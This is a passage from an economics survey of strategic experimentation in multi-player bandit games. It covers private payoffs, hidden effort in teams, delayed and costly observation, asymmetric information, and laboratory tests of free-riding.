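It is an equilibrium because neither player wants to stop sooner. If player 1 used the safe arm in period 2, player 2 would immediately reveal whether their first experiment succeeded, and player 1's payoff from then on would be 0.218, compared with 0.290 from continuing. When player 2 chooses in period 2, player 1 is about to reveal the results of two experiments. Waiting for those results would be worth 0.262 to player 2, but experimenting is worth 0.316. The belief of 0.545 is above p*₂, which is 0.492 here.

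The extra experiments make both players slightly worse off than with public payoffs. Player 1 gets 0.746 and player 2 gets 0.750.

| | Example A, public | Example A, private | Example C, public | Example C, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments if all fail | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Planner's number | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Player 1's payoff | 0.072 | 0.126 | 0.769 | 0.746 |
| Player 2's payoff | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.769 | 0.750 |

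(In Example A with public payoffs, player 1 is the one who experiments.)

In both examples, nobody deceives anybody, and each player makes exactly as many experiments as they would alone. This is true whenever players experiment down to p̂ in equilibrium, because a player's belief must then be well above the lone player's cut-off just before the last experiment. With public payoffs, each player's failures reduce the number of experiments the other makes, so together they make only as many as one lone player would. With private payoffs, they don't notice each other's failures until someone stops, so the total doubles. Doubling is an improvement if the planner wants about twice the lone player's number, as in Example A, but wasteful if a lone player already makes as many as the planner wants, as in Example C.

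So identical players can experiment too much. The differences between players that Hörner and Skrzypacz suspected are not necessary.

### Why players sometimes have to randomize

Let c and g still be 1, and suppose that a good arm succeeds with probability 0.3, the discount factor is 0.9 and the prior is 0.25. The lone player's cut-off is 0.213 and the encouragement cut-off is 0.156. In period 1, player 1 experiments and fails while player 2 watches. Player 1's belief falls to 0.189, which is below the lone player's cut-off but high enough to make pretending attractive.

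Suppose player 1 always stops after a failure. If player 1 uses the risky arm in period 2, player 2 then infers that player 1 had a success and joins in. But this means player 1 gains by continuing after a failure, so always stopping can't be an equilibrium.

Now suppose that player 1 always continues after a failure. Player 2 then learns nothing from the second use and still has a belief of 0.25. Player 2 is about to see the results of both of player 1's experiments and would need a belief of at least 0.301 to experiment too, so player 2 waits. Player 1 gets no help in return for continuing and would do better to stop.

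The players resolve this by randomizing. After a failure, player 1 continues with probability 0.31, so seeing player 1 continue raises player 2's belief from 0.25 to 0.36, just high enough to make player 2 indifferent about experimenting. That belief has to exceed 0.301 because player 2 now also thinks it more likely that player 1 has already succeeded, in which case another experiment would be pointless. Player 2 then experiments with probability 0.34, which makes a failed player 1 indifferent between continuing and stopping.

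If the arm is bad, there is a 69% chance that the players stop after one experiment, a 20% chance that they make two and an 11% chance that they make three. The planner would want three. When they stop after one, their final belief of 0.189 is above the encouragement cut-off. This can't happen in a pure equilibrium with a prior above p*. The theorem that private payoffs never reduce the number of experiments still holds, since a lone player would make only one. But the bounds relative to the planner's number are proved only for pure equilibria.

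Renault and colleagues show that if one failure at belief p* leaves the belief above p̂, as it does here, no pure reasonable equilibrium exists for priors in a range around the lone player's cut-off. This condition always holds for very patient players, unless a good arm succeeds at nearly every try.

### Players who start with different beliefs

Two firms may also disagree about a new process from the start, perhaps because one has done more research. Narayanan (2022), in *Social learning via actions in bandit environments*, allows any number of players with different priors. The players know each other's priors, choose simultaneously, see each other's actions but not payoffs, and can return to the risky arm at any time.

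Narayanan focuses on what he calls cascade equilibria. Each player uses the risky arm until a date set in advance and then stops for good if they have had no success. If someone continues past their date, the others conclude that the arm is good and use it forever.

If all players have the same prior, none of them experiments longer than they would alone. As with public payoffs, the last player to experiment can't influence anyone else by doing so. This agrees with Examples A and C, where each player experiments as much as they would alone and only the total is larger.

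If priors differ, the most optimistic player is always among the last to stop, and so never experiments longer than they would alone, but a more pessimistic player may. In one of Narayanan's examples, player 1 alone would stop after three failures, and players 2 and 3 after five. In equilibrium, player 1 makes a fourth experiment. If player 1 stopped after three, the other two would infer those failures, add them to their own and stop a period later. By continuing for one more period, player 1 keeps them experimenting longer and eventually learns the results of ten of their experiments instead of eight. Player 1 continues in order to hide failures from players who are still hopeful, the same motive as in the model of Renault and colleagues.

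Such equilibria exist under narrower conditions than Narayanan's proofs suggest. He treats a player's last experiment as if the player were alone, but the others are about to reveal their results, which makes the experiment less valuable. This is the difference between p* and p*ₙ, and in Example A it raises the required belief from 0.25 to 0.333. The three-player example still works if, for instance, a good arm succeeds with probability 0.01 and the discount factor is 0.9, but only for a narrow range of priors.

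Narayanan also asks what happens if players can sign contracts before they start. The most optimistic player values the others' future payoffs more than they do, so that player buys all those payoffs and then experiments as a planner with the same prior would. Narayanan suggests this as a reason established firms buy start-ups.

### Why it matters that time runs in periods

All these results assume that a player who chooses an arm must stay with it for a whole period. In continuous time, a switch could last only an instant, so players could agree that a quick switch means "no success so far". They could then achieve anything that players who talk can, including the equilibria with delayed reports. The assumptions that there are two players and that they alternate matter less, and Renault and colleagues expect similar results without them.

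When time is divided into periods, a player must give up the risky arm for a period to reveal a failure, or pay for another experiment to suggest a success. News also takes time to arrive, which is why player 1 gets 0.126 in Example A instead of 0.14.

Period length also affects which equilibria exist. As periods get shorter, the discount factor per period rises towards 1 and the chance of success per period falls towards 0. The condition for experimenting down to p̂ to be an equilibrium then fails at every prior, because a player's last experiment adds very little and the player prefers to wait a moment for the other's results. The equilibria in Examples A and C therefore describe players who learn a lot from each try or discount the future heavily between tries, such as firms that can test a process only once a season. When players can react quickly, the general theorem still guarantees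 at least as many experiments as a lone player would run. How many more they run is harder to determine, because Renault and colleagues consider a complete description of the reasonable equilibria out of reach, especially when players randomize.

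## Hidden actions, delayed news and paid observation

When actions are hidden, players see one another's results but not one another's effort. This reduces free-riding when the news is good, even though players can shirk unnoticed.

### Partners who share a success

In *Collaborating*, Bonatti and Hörner study a team whose project may or may not be feasible. A single success by any member completes the project and brings every member the same reward. Members cannot see each other's effort, and each bears the cost of their own.

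In Example D, two partners each get 1 from a success. Working full-time costs a partner 0.25 per unit of time, and one full-time partner completes a feasible project in one unit of time on average. The discount rate is 0.25, and both partners start with a belief of 0.5 that the project is feasible. A lone player works until the belief falls to 0.25, below which the expected reward no longer covers the cost. This is also the myopic cut-off, because a success ends the project and the player can't use the knowledge afterwards. Two cooperating partners would continue until the belief falls to 0.125.

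Suppose one partner considers putting off a little work. At belief p, a unit of work has a net value of p − 0.25, so delaying it costs 0.25 × (p − 0.25) per unit of time through discounting. But the other partner may succeed in the meantime and make the work unnecessary, which saves 0.25 × p × the other's effort. In a symmetric equilibrium the cost and the saving are equal, and each partner's effort is

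k = 1 − 0.25/p.

In a team of two, each partner works half-time at a belief of 0.5. As failures lower the belief towards 0.25, effort falls but never stops. At any given belief, a player's partners put in the same total effort however many there are. At a belief of 0.5, two partners together put in 1 unit of effort and ten put in only 0.56, so a larger team takes longer to finish.

If effort is visible, the partners in the symmetric Markov equilibrium work much less:

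| Belief | Each partner's effort if hidden | Each partner's effort if visible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Whether effort is hidden or visible, the team does about 1.10 units of work before its belief falls to 0.25. If one partner visibly skips some of that work, both know that less work has failed than planned, so they stay more hopeful and later share the skipped work. If the partner skips it secretly, the other grows pessimistic on schedule and does no extra work, so the shirker has to make up for all of it or leave it undone.

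In Example D, the team learns much more slowly when effort is visible. Without a success, the belief falls from 0.5 to 0.3 in about 16 units of time when effort is visible and in 1.3 when it is hidden. A lone player's payoff is 0.104. Each partner gets 0.113 with visible effort, 0.194 with hidden effort and 0.237 if they cooperate.

Better monitoring therefore need not help a team, but Bonatti and Hörner find that a deadline does. Just before a deadline, a partner can no longer put work off, and so works full-time at any belief above 0.25. Hörner and Skrzypacz also mention a proposal by Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir for a black-out phase, in which the team shares no information. *Uncertainty-driven cooperation* (Cetemen, Hwang and Kaya, 2020) studies a related setting in which team members receive feedback on their progress before the project is finished. Members can then encourage one another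 by making the project look more promising, but restricting their access to feedback can still raise their effort.

The harm from visible effort depends on how past work affects the chance that further work will succeed. *Projects with Uncertain Requirements and Deadlines* restates the model of *Collaborating* as a project that needs an unknown, possibly infinite, amount of effort. The longer the team has worked without success, the less likely the next hour is to bring it. If past work instead brought the team closer to finishing, seeing a partner shirk would presumably make the others less eager to work.

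### Hidden actions without a shared reward

Unlike in the earlier bandit games, effort in Example D is hidden and one partner's success also benefits the other. Bonatti and Hörner (2016), in *Learning to Disagree in a Game of Experimentation*, make only the first change. They hide the players' actions in the exponential bandit of Keller and colleagues, where a success benefits only the player who has it. In the only symmetric equilibrium, everybody works full-time until the belief reaches the lone player's cut-off.

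This was not an equilibrium with visible actions, because a player could rest while the others brought the belief down to the cut-off. When actions are hidden, the others stop at the planned time even if somebody has rested. A player who rests will still want to experiment until their own belief reaches the cut-off, but will have to do so later and alone.

The partners in Example D worked part-time because one partner's success saved the other the cost of working. Without a shared reward, a player who learns that the arm is good wants to use it anyway, so waiting saves nothing and only delays the information.

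In the earlier numerical example for this model, the lone player's cut-off is 0.25. At a belief of 0.34, each of two players gets 0.075 when actions are hidden and 0.036 in the symmetric Markov equilibrium with visible actions. With visible actions, the players could get up to 0.075 by punishing anyone who shirks. Cooperating players would get 0.097.

The delay disappears, but players in total still experiment only as much as a lone player would, the same amount as in the benchmark with visible actions and payoffs. Bonatti and Hörner suggest that a subsidy could deal with the remaining shortfall.

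### Hidden actions when news is bad

With bad news, players are better off if they can see one another's actions. Suppose that in the earlier example with breakdowns, everyone sees a breakdown but nobody sees who is running the risky machine. Bonatti and Hörner compare this to tax evasion by people who don't know how good the authorities are at detecting it. Evasion is private until someone is caught, when it usually becomes public.

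When players can see each other's actions, a player who leaves the machine idle keeps the others' confidence down, so they experiment less, which hurts the idle player too. When actions are hidden, leaving the machine idle doesn't discourage the others, and running it without a breakdown raises only that player's own confidence.

The encouragement effect therefore disappears when actions are hidden. Players in a group of any size start experimenting only if their belief that the machine is good is above 0.6, the same threshold as for a lone player. Two players with visible actions start above 0.544, and ten cooperating players would start above 0.21.

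At beliefs above 0.667, both players start at once, as they do when actions are visible. Between 0.6 and 0.667, no pair of fixed starting dates is an equilibrium. Suppose the belief is 0.64:

- If player 2 starts at once, player 1 prefers to watch until the belief reaches 0.667, which takes 0.12 units of time.
- If player 1 is going to start at 0.12, player 2 would rather not start at once, and prefers to follow player 1 at 0.24.
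- Each would go on planning to start after the other, until the other's date was later than 0.64. Waiting that long isn't worthwhile, so the player would start at once, and the same reasoning would begin again.

When actions are visible, players can divide their effort between the two machines. When actions are hidden and news comes as breakdowns, they can't, because experimenting makes a player want to experiment more. Suppose a player is indifferent between the machines and secretly uses the risky one slightly more than planned. If nothing breaks, the player becomes more confident than planned and wants to use it full-time. A player who uses it slightly less becomes more pessimistic than planned and wants to stop. When news comes as successes, the effect is reversed. A player who secretly rests is less discouraged by the lack of a success than the others are, and so wants to go back to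 work. Partners in a team can therefore settle on part-time effort.

Each player must therefore choose a starting date at random and use the risky machine full-time from then on, until a breakdown. At a belief of 0.64, a player starts at once with probability 0.19, at time 0.47 with probability 0.59, and at some moment in between with probability 0.22. Bonatti and Hörner prove that this is the only equilibrium for two players and the only symmetric equilibrium for larger groups.

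As a result, the players come to disagree although they have the same prior and see the same breakdowns. Neither knows when the other began. If nothing has broken by time 0.47, a player who started at once has a belief of 0.76. A player who is only starting now has a belief of 0.67, because the lack of breakdowns might mean that the other player was waiting too.

The table gives the expected cost per player, where 2 is the cost of using the safe machine forever.

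| Belief that the machine is good | Lone player | Two players, hidden actions | Two players, visible actions | Two cooperating players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.96 | 1.80 |
| 0.60 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.65 | 1.60 |
| 0.64 | 1.80 | 1.60 | 1.45 | 1.44 |

The column for visible actions refers to the symmetric Markov equilibrium. At a belief of 0.64, two players lose nearly half of their gain from playing together if their actions are hidden. Adding players doesn't help, since each of ten players with hidden actions would also have a cost of 1.60. They would wait longer for one another, some until their belief reached 0.73.

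Part of this loss comes from starting too late and part from starting at different times. Bonatti and Hörner show that a mediator can reduce the second part, and make both players better off, by privately recommending a date to each and making the two dates slightly more likely to be close together. They also propose that the players insure one another, so that whoever has a breakdown gets partial compensation from the rest. With the right terms, this makes the efficient outcome an equilibrium whether or not players see one another's actions.

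Bonatti and Hörner think their result may help explain why new technologies spread unevenly, and cite differences between US states in how fast people took up hybrid corn, tractors, computers and beta-blockers. This pattern is consistent with their result, but many other factors, such as soil or income, could also explain it.

### News that arrives late

In *Observation delays in teams and effort cycles*, Gordon, Marlats and Ménager (2021) study a team like the one in *Collaborating*, except that a player learns of a partner's success only after a fixed delay. In equilibrium, the players alternate between working full-time and not working at all.

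Example D shows where the cycles come from. At a belief of 0.5, putting off a unit of work loses 0.0625 per unit of time and saves 0.125 times the partner's effort. Without a delay, the loss and the saving balance when the partner works half-time. With a delay, the saving depends roughly on how hard the partner was working when the news now arriving was produced. Waiting saves about twice what it loses if the partner was working full-time then, and saves nothing if the partner was resting, because no news is on the way.

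At the start, no news can arrive until the delay has passed, so both partners work hard. They pause when the results of that first effort are due. Because they paused, there is a later stretch when no news can arrive, and they go back to work. Gordon and colleagues find that the pauses become shorter and more frequent as information travels faster.

Players in this model still free-ride, resting to profit from a partner's work, but they do so in bursts. A small delay in news can be useful because it raises the average effort of patient players, who then finish the project sooner on average. This agrees with the finding that partners do worse when they see each other's effort, since in both cases faster information gives players more reason to wait. Larger teams also have higher payoffs in this model.

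Cycles can also arise between rivals. Klein, Marlats and Ménager (2026), in *Racing with a rearview mirror*, model a research race in which investments produce results only after a lag, so anyone who invests more now may be paying for something a competitor has already achieved. Periods of falling investment alternate with complete breaks, but the breaks vanish when the lag is short enough. Without a lag, investment stays constant until the common belief reaches a threshold and then ends for good, as under the benchmark's stopping rule.

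### Paying to see the others

In the models so far, players don't choose what they can see. But an oil company may have to spend money to find out where its rivals are drilling and what they have found. *Strategic communication in exponential bandit problems* (Marlats and Ménager, 2011) adds a cost of information to the model of Keller and colleagues. A player who doesn't pay can't see the other player's actions or results.

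They compare three arrangements. In the first, a player pays to observe the other. In the second, the two exchange information only while both pay. In the third, a player pays to show their own actions and results to the other.

Players never pay to show their results, because only a success could induce the other player to reveal anything useful in return, and a player who has succeeded has nothing left to learn.

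When players must pay to observe each other, there is one symmetric equilibrium. Very optimistic players use the risky arm full-time and don't pay, because the information isn't worth its price. At intermediate beliefs, players pay and divide their effort between the arms. Very pessimistic players use the safe arm and don't pay.

In the numerical case with a lone player's cut-off of 0.25, suppose that observing costs 0.05 per unit of time. At a belief of 0.34, each of two players puts in 0.27 of full effort, compared with 0.11 when observing is free, but their payoffs are 0.036 in both cases. A player pays to observe only if the other works hard enough to make it worthwhile, and in equilibrium the other's extra effort is worth exactly the 0.05 that observing costs. Effort also no longer falls to zero near the cut-off. Each player still puts in 0.1 of full effort there, so the belief actually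 reaches 0.25.

Marlats and Ménager find that total experimentation rises with the cost of observing other players, because players who don't observe each other grow pessimistic only from their own failures, as they do when payoffs are private. Learning is fastest at an intermediate cost. If observing is free, players wait for each other to experiment, and if it costs too much, they learn only from their own results.

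Players can also take turns when they pay to observe, with one experimenting while the other rests and watches. In the exchange arrangement, taking turns fails at any positive cost, because the player who experiments learns nothing from the one who rests and so won't pay for the exchange. Taking turns made players with free information better off than in the symmetric equilibrium, so that gain depends on how the information reaches the player who rests.

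The published version, *Strategic observation with exponential bandits* (Marlats and Menager 2021), changes the rules so that two players choose when to start and stop observing each other, and a player who stops can't start again. It constructs equilibria with the same order of events, in which players experiment full-time before they begin to observe and part-time afterwards. In both versions, free-riding of the kind found with public payoffs begins only once players have paid to observe each other.

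### One player who knows more at the start

Even when players see all actions and payoffs, one of them may start out knowing more. For example, a specialist physician may have a better idea than a general practitioner of whether a new drug works. *Strategic Experimentation with Asymmetric Information* (Dong, 2016) adds this difference in knowledge to the two-player model of Keller and colleagues. Before play begins, one player privately gets an inconclusive good or bad signal about the risky arm. The other player knows that the first has received a signal but not which one.

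The informed player's effort now affects the other player's beliefs in two ways. Everyone sees that it has not produced a success, which is discouraging. But continued hard work also suggests that the signal may have been good. A player with a bad signal can exploit this by working as if it had been good, much as an unsuccessful player in the model of Renault and colleagues does by continuing to use the risky arm.

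In the same numerical case, suppose a player with a bad signal has reached a belief of 0.2. If this player stops, the other realizes that the signal was bad and stops too, so both get a payoff of 0. Continuing full-time brings an expected loss of 0.6 per unit of time, and each unit of effort by either player produces information worth 0.4. The player with the bad signal is therefore willing to continue if total effort is 1.5, so the other must work half-time.

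The same calculation at other beliefs gives the path of the other player's effort:

| Belief of a player with a bad signal | Effort the other player must supply |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 0.167 | 1 |

The less informed player works harder and harder while no success arrives, at beliefs between the lone player's cut-off of 0.25 and the cooperative cut-off of 0.167. Both players would have stopped at these beliefs if the signal had been public. The less informed player keeps working because an informed player with a bad signal gives up with some probability at every moment. The longer the informed player persists, the more likely it is that the signal was good, and this offsets the lack of success. Dong calls this a mutual encouragement effect.

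The equilibrium exists if the signal is informative enough and a bad signal is not too unlikely. Without the first condition, a player with a good signal might not want to keep working. Once the informed player stops and so reveals a bad signal, the players share one belief again and behave as in the symmetric Markov equilibrium. They free-ride again, as in the benchmark, but experimentation has already gone further than it would have with a public signal.

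A planner who has such a signal and wants the highest total payoff should therefore sometimes tell only one player. Dong shows that telling one is better than telling both if the signal is precise enough, and that telling both is always better than telling neither. The less informed player gains from the secrecy, and so does the informed player if the signal is bad. If the signal is good, the informed player loses, because the other experiments less than they would if they knew. This loss is small when the signal is precise, because a player who is already nearly sure has little to learn from the other's experiments.

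Dong relates the result to studies of farmers. In northern Mozambique, Bandiera and Rasul found that experienced farmers were more likely to adopt a new crop and were less sensitive to whether others did. In Ghana, Conley and Udry found that novices responded much more strongly than others to news about a fertilizer. Both findings would also fit farmers who don't look ahead and simply differ in how much they know. Dong's model also predicts that experienced farmers should react less to bad news when their neighbours are inexperienced than when their neighbours know as much as they do, which would distinguish it from this simpler explanation.

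The less informed player would also refuse to learn the signal for free. If the signal were bad, they would no longer be willing to work, and the informed player would stop too, having nobody left to encourage.

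## What people do in the laboratory

Economists have tested only a small part of this theory in the laboratory, almost always with public payoffs. Laboratory experiments have an advantage over field data because the experimenter knows what each participant has seen, and so can calculate what that participant should believe at any moment. But people make mistakes in bandit problems even when they play alone, so a group that experiments too little isn't necessarily free-riding.

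### People playing alone

*A Short Survey on Bandit Experiments* (Hudja and Woods, 2024) reports that people choosing between a safe arm and a single risky arm tend to give up on the risky arm too early. When all the arms are unfamiliar, people instead explore too much, choosing arms that currently look worse more often than they should. It is not clear why behavior differs between the two settings. People may value information differently in each, or they may always undervalue it and try unpromising arms for some other reason.

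People's choices may be partly random and partly habitual. Hudja and Woods (2025), in *Strategies in the multi-armed bandit*, compared many rules of behaviour with what participants did when choosing between two or three unfamiliar arms. Most participants were best described by rules in which they favoured arms that had paid well, chose more randomly when the arms looked similar, and leaned towards the arm they had used last.

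A test of free-riding therefore needs to compare people in groups with people who are effectively alone, and not only with the theoretical optimum.

### Free-riding and taking turns

In *Bandits in the lab*, Hoelzemann and Klein (2021) made this comparison with 100 participants in Sydney, who played the exponential bandit of Keller and colleagues in groups of two or three. The safe arm paid 10 points per second. A good risky arm paid 2,500 points at random moments, once every 100 seconds on average, and a bad one paid nothing. The risky arm had a prior probability of 0.5 of being good. Each game ended at a random time, after 120 seconds on average, which gives players the same incentives as discounting.

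In half of the groups, all members' risky arms had the same quality. In the other half, the computer drew the quality of each member's risky arm separately. Everyone could see the other members' choices and payoffs, but participants could learn about their own arm from these only in the first kind of group. Each group played six games, and Hoelzemann and Klein used the same random draws for both kinds of group.

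With these numbers, the myopic cut-off is 0.4 and the lone player's is 0.233. A planner would have two players continue until 0.164 and three until 0.127. (The article lists 0.103 and 0.054, but these don't agree with its own formula.)

Hoelzemann and Klein compared two kinds of equilibrium to see which describes behaviour better. In the best equilibrium with rewards and punishments, all players work until the belief reaches 0.233 and then stop, as they would alone. In Markov equilibria, some players rest earlier and take turns. Participants had to use one arm at a time, which rules out the symmetric Markov equilibrium, where players divide their effort between the arms. In every remaining Markov equilibrium, at least one player rests whenever the belief is between 0.233 and about 0.35.

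| | Pairs, same quality | Pairs, separate qualities | Threes, same quality | Threes, separate qualities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the risky arm, all beliefs | 59% | 82% | 54% | 84% |
| Time on the risky arm, beliefs from 0.233 to about 0.35 | 51% | 78% | 51% | 78% |
| Time on the risky arm, beliefs above about 0.37 | 68% | 90% | 63% | 93% |
| Players who used a cut-off | 29% | 83% | 33% | 79% |
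| Time with exactly one player experimenting | 63% | 20% | 50% | 8% |
| Switches between arms per player | 3.1 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 0.8 |

The figures count only the time before a player learned that their arm was good.

Participants rested much more when they could learn from one another, and they often left one member to experiment alone. Few used cut-offs in that case, although most did when the others' results were irrelevant to them. Hoelzemann and Klein conclude that behaviour looks more like a Markov equilibrium than like the best equilibrium, though the evidence is stronger for pairs than for groups of three. In the supplement, they show that participants who could learn from one another experimented less in five of the six games, the exception being a game in which one player had a success after 9 seconds.

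But much of the resting doesn't fit any equilibrium. At beliefs above about 0.37, a player should experiment whatever the others do. Yet the gap between the two kinds of group was nearly as large at these beliefs as at lower ones, and for groups of three it was slightly larger. In pairs, the first switch to the safe arm came after 18 seconds on average. Even if both players had experimented until then, the belief would still have been 0.41, where the risky arm pays more than the safe one on average. Hoelzemann and Klein suggest that participants meant to free-ride at the right beliefs but misjudged when they had reached them. Participants may also have liked the idea of taking turns.

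Participants also had little money at stake in choosing between the equilibria. In a pair, each player earns only about 10 points more in the best equilibrium than in a Markov equilibrium, out of roughly 1,700. The difference is about ten Australian cents, and only one of the six games counted for payment. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people free-ride than that they reject the best equilibrium.

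### Do groups experiment more or less than one person?

Pairs of participants spent an average of 59% of their time on the risky arm. Given how long the games lasted and when successes came, the best equilibrium predicts 61% and the Markov equilibria predict 60%. The averages are close because two mistakes offset each other. Participants experimented too little while they should have been optimistic, and too much once they should have been pessimistic.

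Only two of the six games lasted long enough to show the second mistake clearly. At beliefs below 0.233, where no player should experiment, pairs still used the risky arm about half the time and groups of three about a third of the time. Participants whose arms had separate qualities used it 66% to 76% of the time. This last figure probably overstates typical behaviour, because only someone who had already persisted with the risky arm for about two minutes could reach such a low belief. Groups whose members could learn from one another did not experiment more than the others, so Hoelzemann and Klein find no encouragement effect, as the theory predicts for conclusive successes.

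OSub Kwon measured the total more directly in *Strategic Experimentation with Uniform Bandit*, according to an abstract in the University of Melbourne's *Experimental Economics Seminar* programme. Kwon changed the model so that participants needed almost no calculation to work out the correct belief. The median participant playing alone produced almost exactly the predicted amount of information. Groups tended to produce more than their members did alone, although theory predicts they would not.

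The two experiments are compatible, since a group can work more slowly than a lone player and still do more before it gives up. Punishments don't explain what people did in either experiment. Like players in a Markov equilibrium, Kwon's participants reacted to the belief and not to how the others had behaved earlier. Why groups continue for so long is still unexplained.

### Letting the other person go first

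*Strategic Experimentation in the Lab* (Boyce, Bruner and McKee, 2016) uses a simpler game in which it is clear who should free-ride. In the working-paper version, *Be My Guinea Pig* (2009), 52 participants played in pairs for 20 rounds. In each round, they chose twice between a safe payment and three draws from an urn with an unknown share of red balls. Each red ball paid $5. Both players saw the results of the first draws before choosing again.

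The safe payment was $4, $8 or $12, and players knew their partner's. If all shares of red balls are equally likely, three draws are worth $7.50 on average. A player with $4 should therefore draw, and one with $12 should not. The interesting player is the one with $8, who loses 50 cents on average by drawing in the first period:

- If the partner has $12 and so won't draw, the information from three draws is worth $1.25 in the second period. The player should draw.
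- If the partner has $4 and will draw anyway, a second set of draws adds only 14 cents' worth of information. The player should watch.

Players with $4 drew 95% of the time in the first period, and players with $12 only 2%. Players with $8 drew 47% of the time when their partner had $12 and 22% of the time when their partner had $4. So players with $8 free-rode on partners who were likely to draw, but much less consistently than they should have.

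A player who failed to draw alongside a $12 partner lost 75 cents on average, and 53% made this mistake. A player who drew alongside a $4 partner lost 36 cents, and 22% made that one. Carelessness alone doesn't explain this pattern, because people usually avoid the more expensive mistake. It suggests that the participants undervalued information, as Boyce and colleagues conclude. Hoelzemann and Klein point out that some participants may instead have avoided the draws because they disliked unknown odds, since nobody told them how likely each kind of urn was.

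Habit also affected whether players drew. Those who had drawn in the first period were about 20 percentage points more likely to draw in the second, after controlling for the results of the first draws.

### Visible and hidden effort

The theory of teams predicts that partners who share the reward from a success work harder when they can't see each other's effort. Brütt tested this in *How teams overcome free-riding in strategic experimentation* (2025), with 384 participants in a two-stage version of Bonatti and Hörner's model. Two partners worked on a project that had a 50% chance of being feasible, and a success by either paid both €13. In some pairs, each partner saw the other's first-stage effort before choosing again.

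| | Hidden effort | Visible effort |
|---|---|---|
| First stage, predicted | 34% | 10% |
| First stage, observed | 61% | 71% |
| Second stage, predicted | 65% | 77% |
| Second stage, observed | 34% | 27% |

Participants put in far more effort in the first stage than predicted. Making effort visible seems to have raised it instead of lowering it, from 61% to 71% of the maximum, although this difference is only borderline statistically significant. A planner would want full effort in the first stage, so these teams were closer to efficiency than to equilibrium.

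The prediction for visible effort relies on partners holding back at first to avoid discouraging each other. Brütt asked participants for their beliefs and found that they understood this danger. They became more pessimistic after seeing a partner work hard, and expected their own hard work to make the partner more pessimistic too.

However, Brütt's estimates imply that participants cut second-stage effort by only about 1 point for every 10 points of first-stage effort they saw from their partner. At the effort levels Brütt observed, a participant who followed Bayes' rule and maximized their own payoff would cut it by about 4.5 points. Participants therefore had much less reason to hold back effort in the first stage than they would in theory.

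Weak discouragement can't explain why effort was higher when it was visible. Visibility had a similar effect when partners worked on separate projects, where players can't learn about their own chances from a partner's failures, so learning about the project is probably not the cause. Brütt's explanation is that people set an example. Participants changed partners after every round within a group of six, and those who had seen hard work in earlier rounds worked harder themselves. Markov equilibrium excludes this kind of response to past behaviour, and Kwon did not find it. Partners in Brütt's experiment shared the reward from a success, which may have made them feel more like a team.

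### Hidden results

Nobody seems to have run a laboratory bandit game in which players see each other's actions but not each other's payoffs. Hoelzemann and Klein suggested it for future research in 2021, and Hudja and Woods's 2024 survey lists no such experiment. Brütt did the opposite, hiding players' effort and showing their successes.

The nearest test is Deck and Kimbrough's experiment on innovation contests, which Hudja and Woods summarize. Contests did better when contestants did not hear of one another's successes. This fits the idea that hiding results can prolong experimentation. But the contestants were competing for a prize, so when they heard of a success, they also learned that there was less left to win. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate what they learned about the risky arm.

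Hoelzemann and Klein tracked participants' eye movements. In pairs, 39% of participants' glances went to the partner's payoffs when the arms had the same quality, and 14% when they had separate qualities. But the same display showed both what the partner chose and what the partner earned, so the data don't separate the two sources of information.

After the 175 successes in Hoelzemann and Klein's games, only six participants left the risky arm, five of them for just a few seconds. Participants without a success left it often. An unexpected pause was therefore strong evidence of failure in this experiment, though these players had no results to hide. Renault and colleagues also assume that a pause signals failure, while in the silent phase of Heidhues and colleagues it signals success.

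Continuing would be a much weaker signal. When the arms had separate qualities, participants without a success still used the risky arm 78% of the time at beliefs between 0.233 and about 0.35. If players with private payoffs behaved the same way, seeing a partner on the risky arm at a given moment would raise the odds that the partner had already succeeded by a factor of only about 1.3. Players who persist out of habit would weaken the signal further.

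Hiding the payoffs in Hoelzemann and Klein's design would not be enough to test Renault and colleagues' prediction that private payoffs lead to more experimentation. Participants could change arms every second, so they could have used a brief switch as a message and lost only a few points. An experimenter would have to make each choice last long enough that switching to send a message would lose a participant many points.
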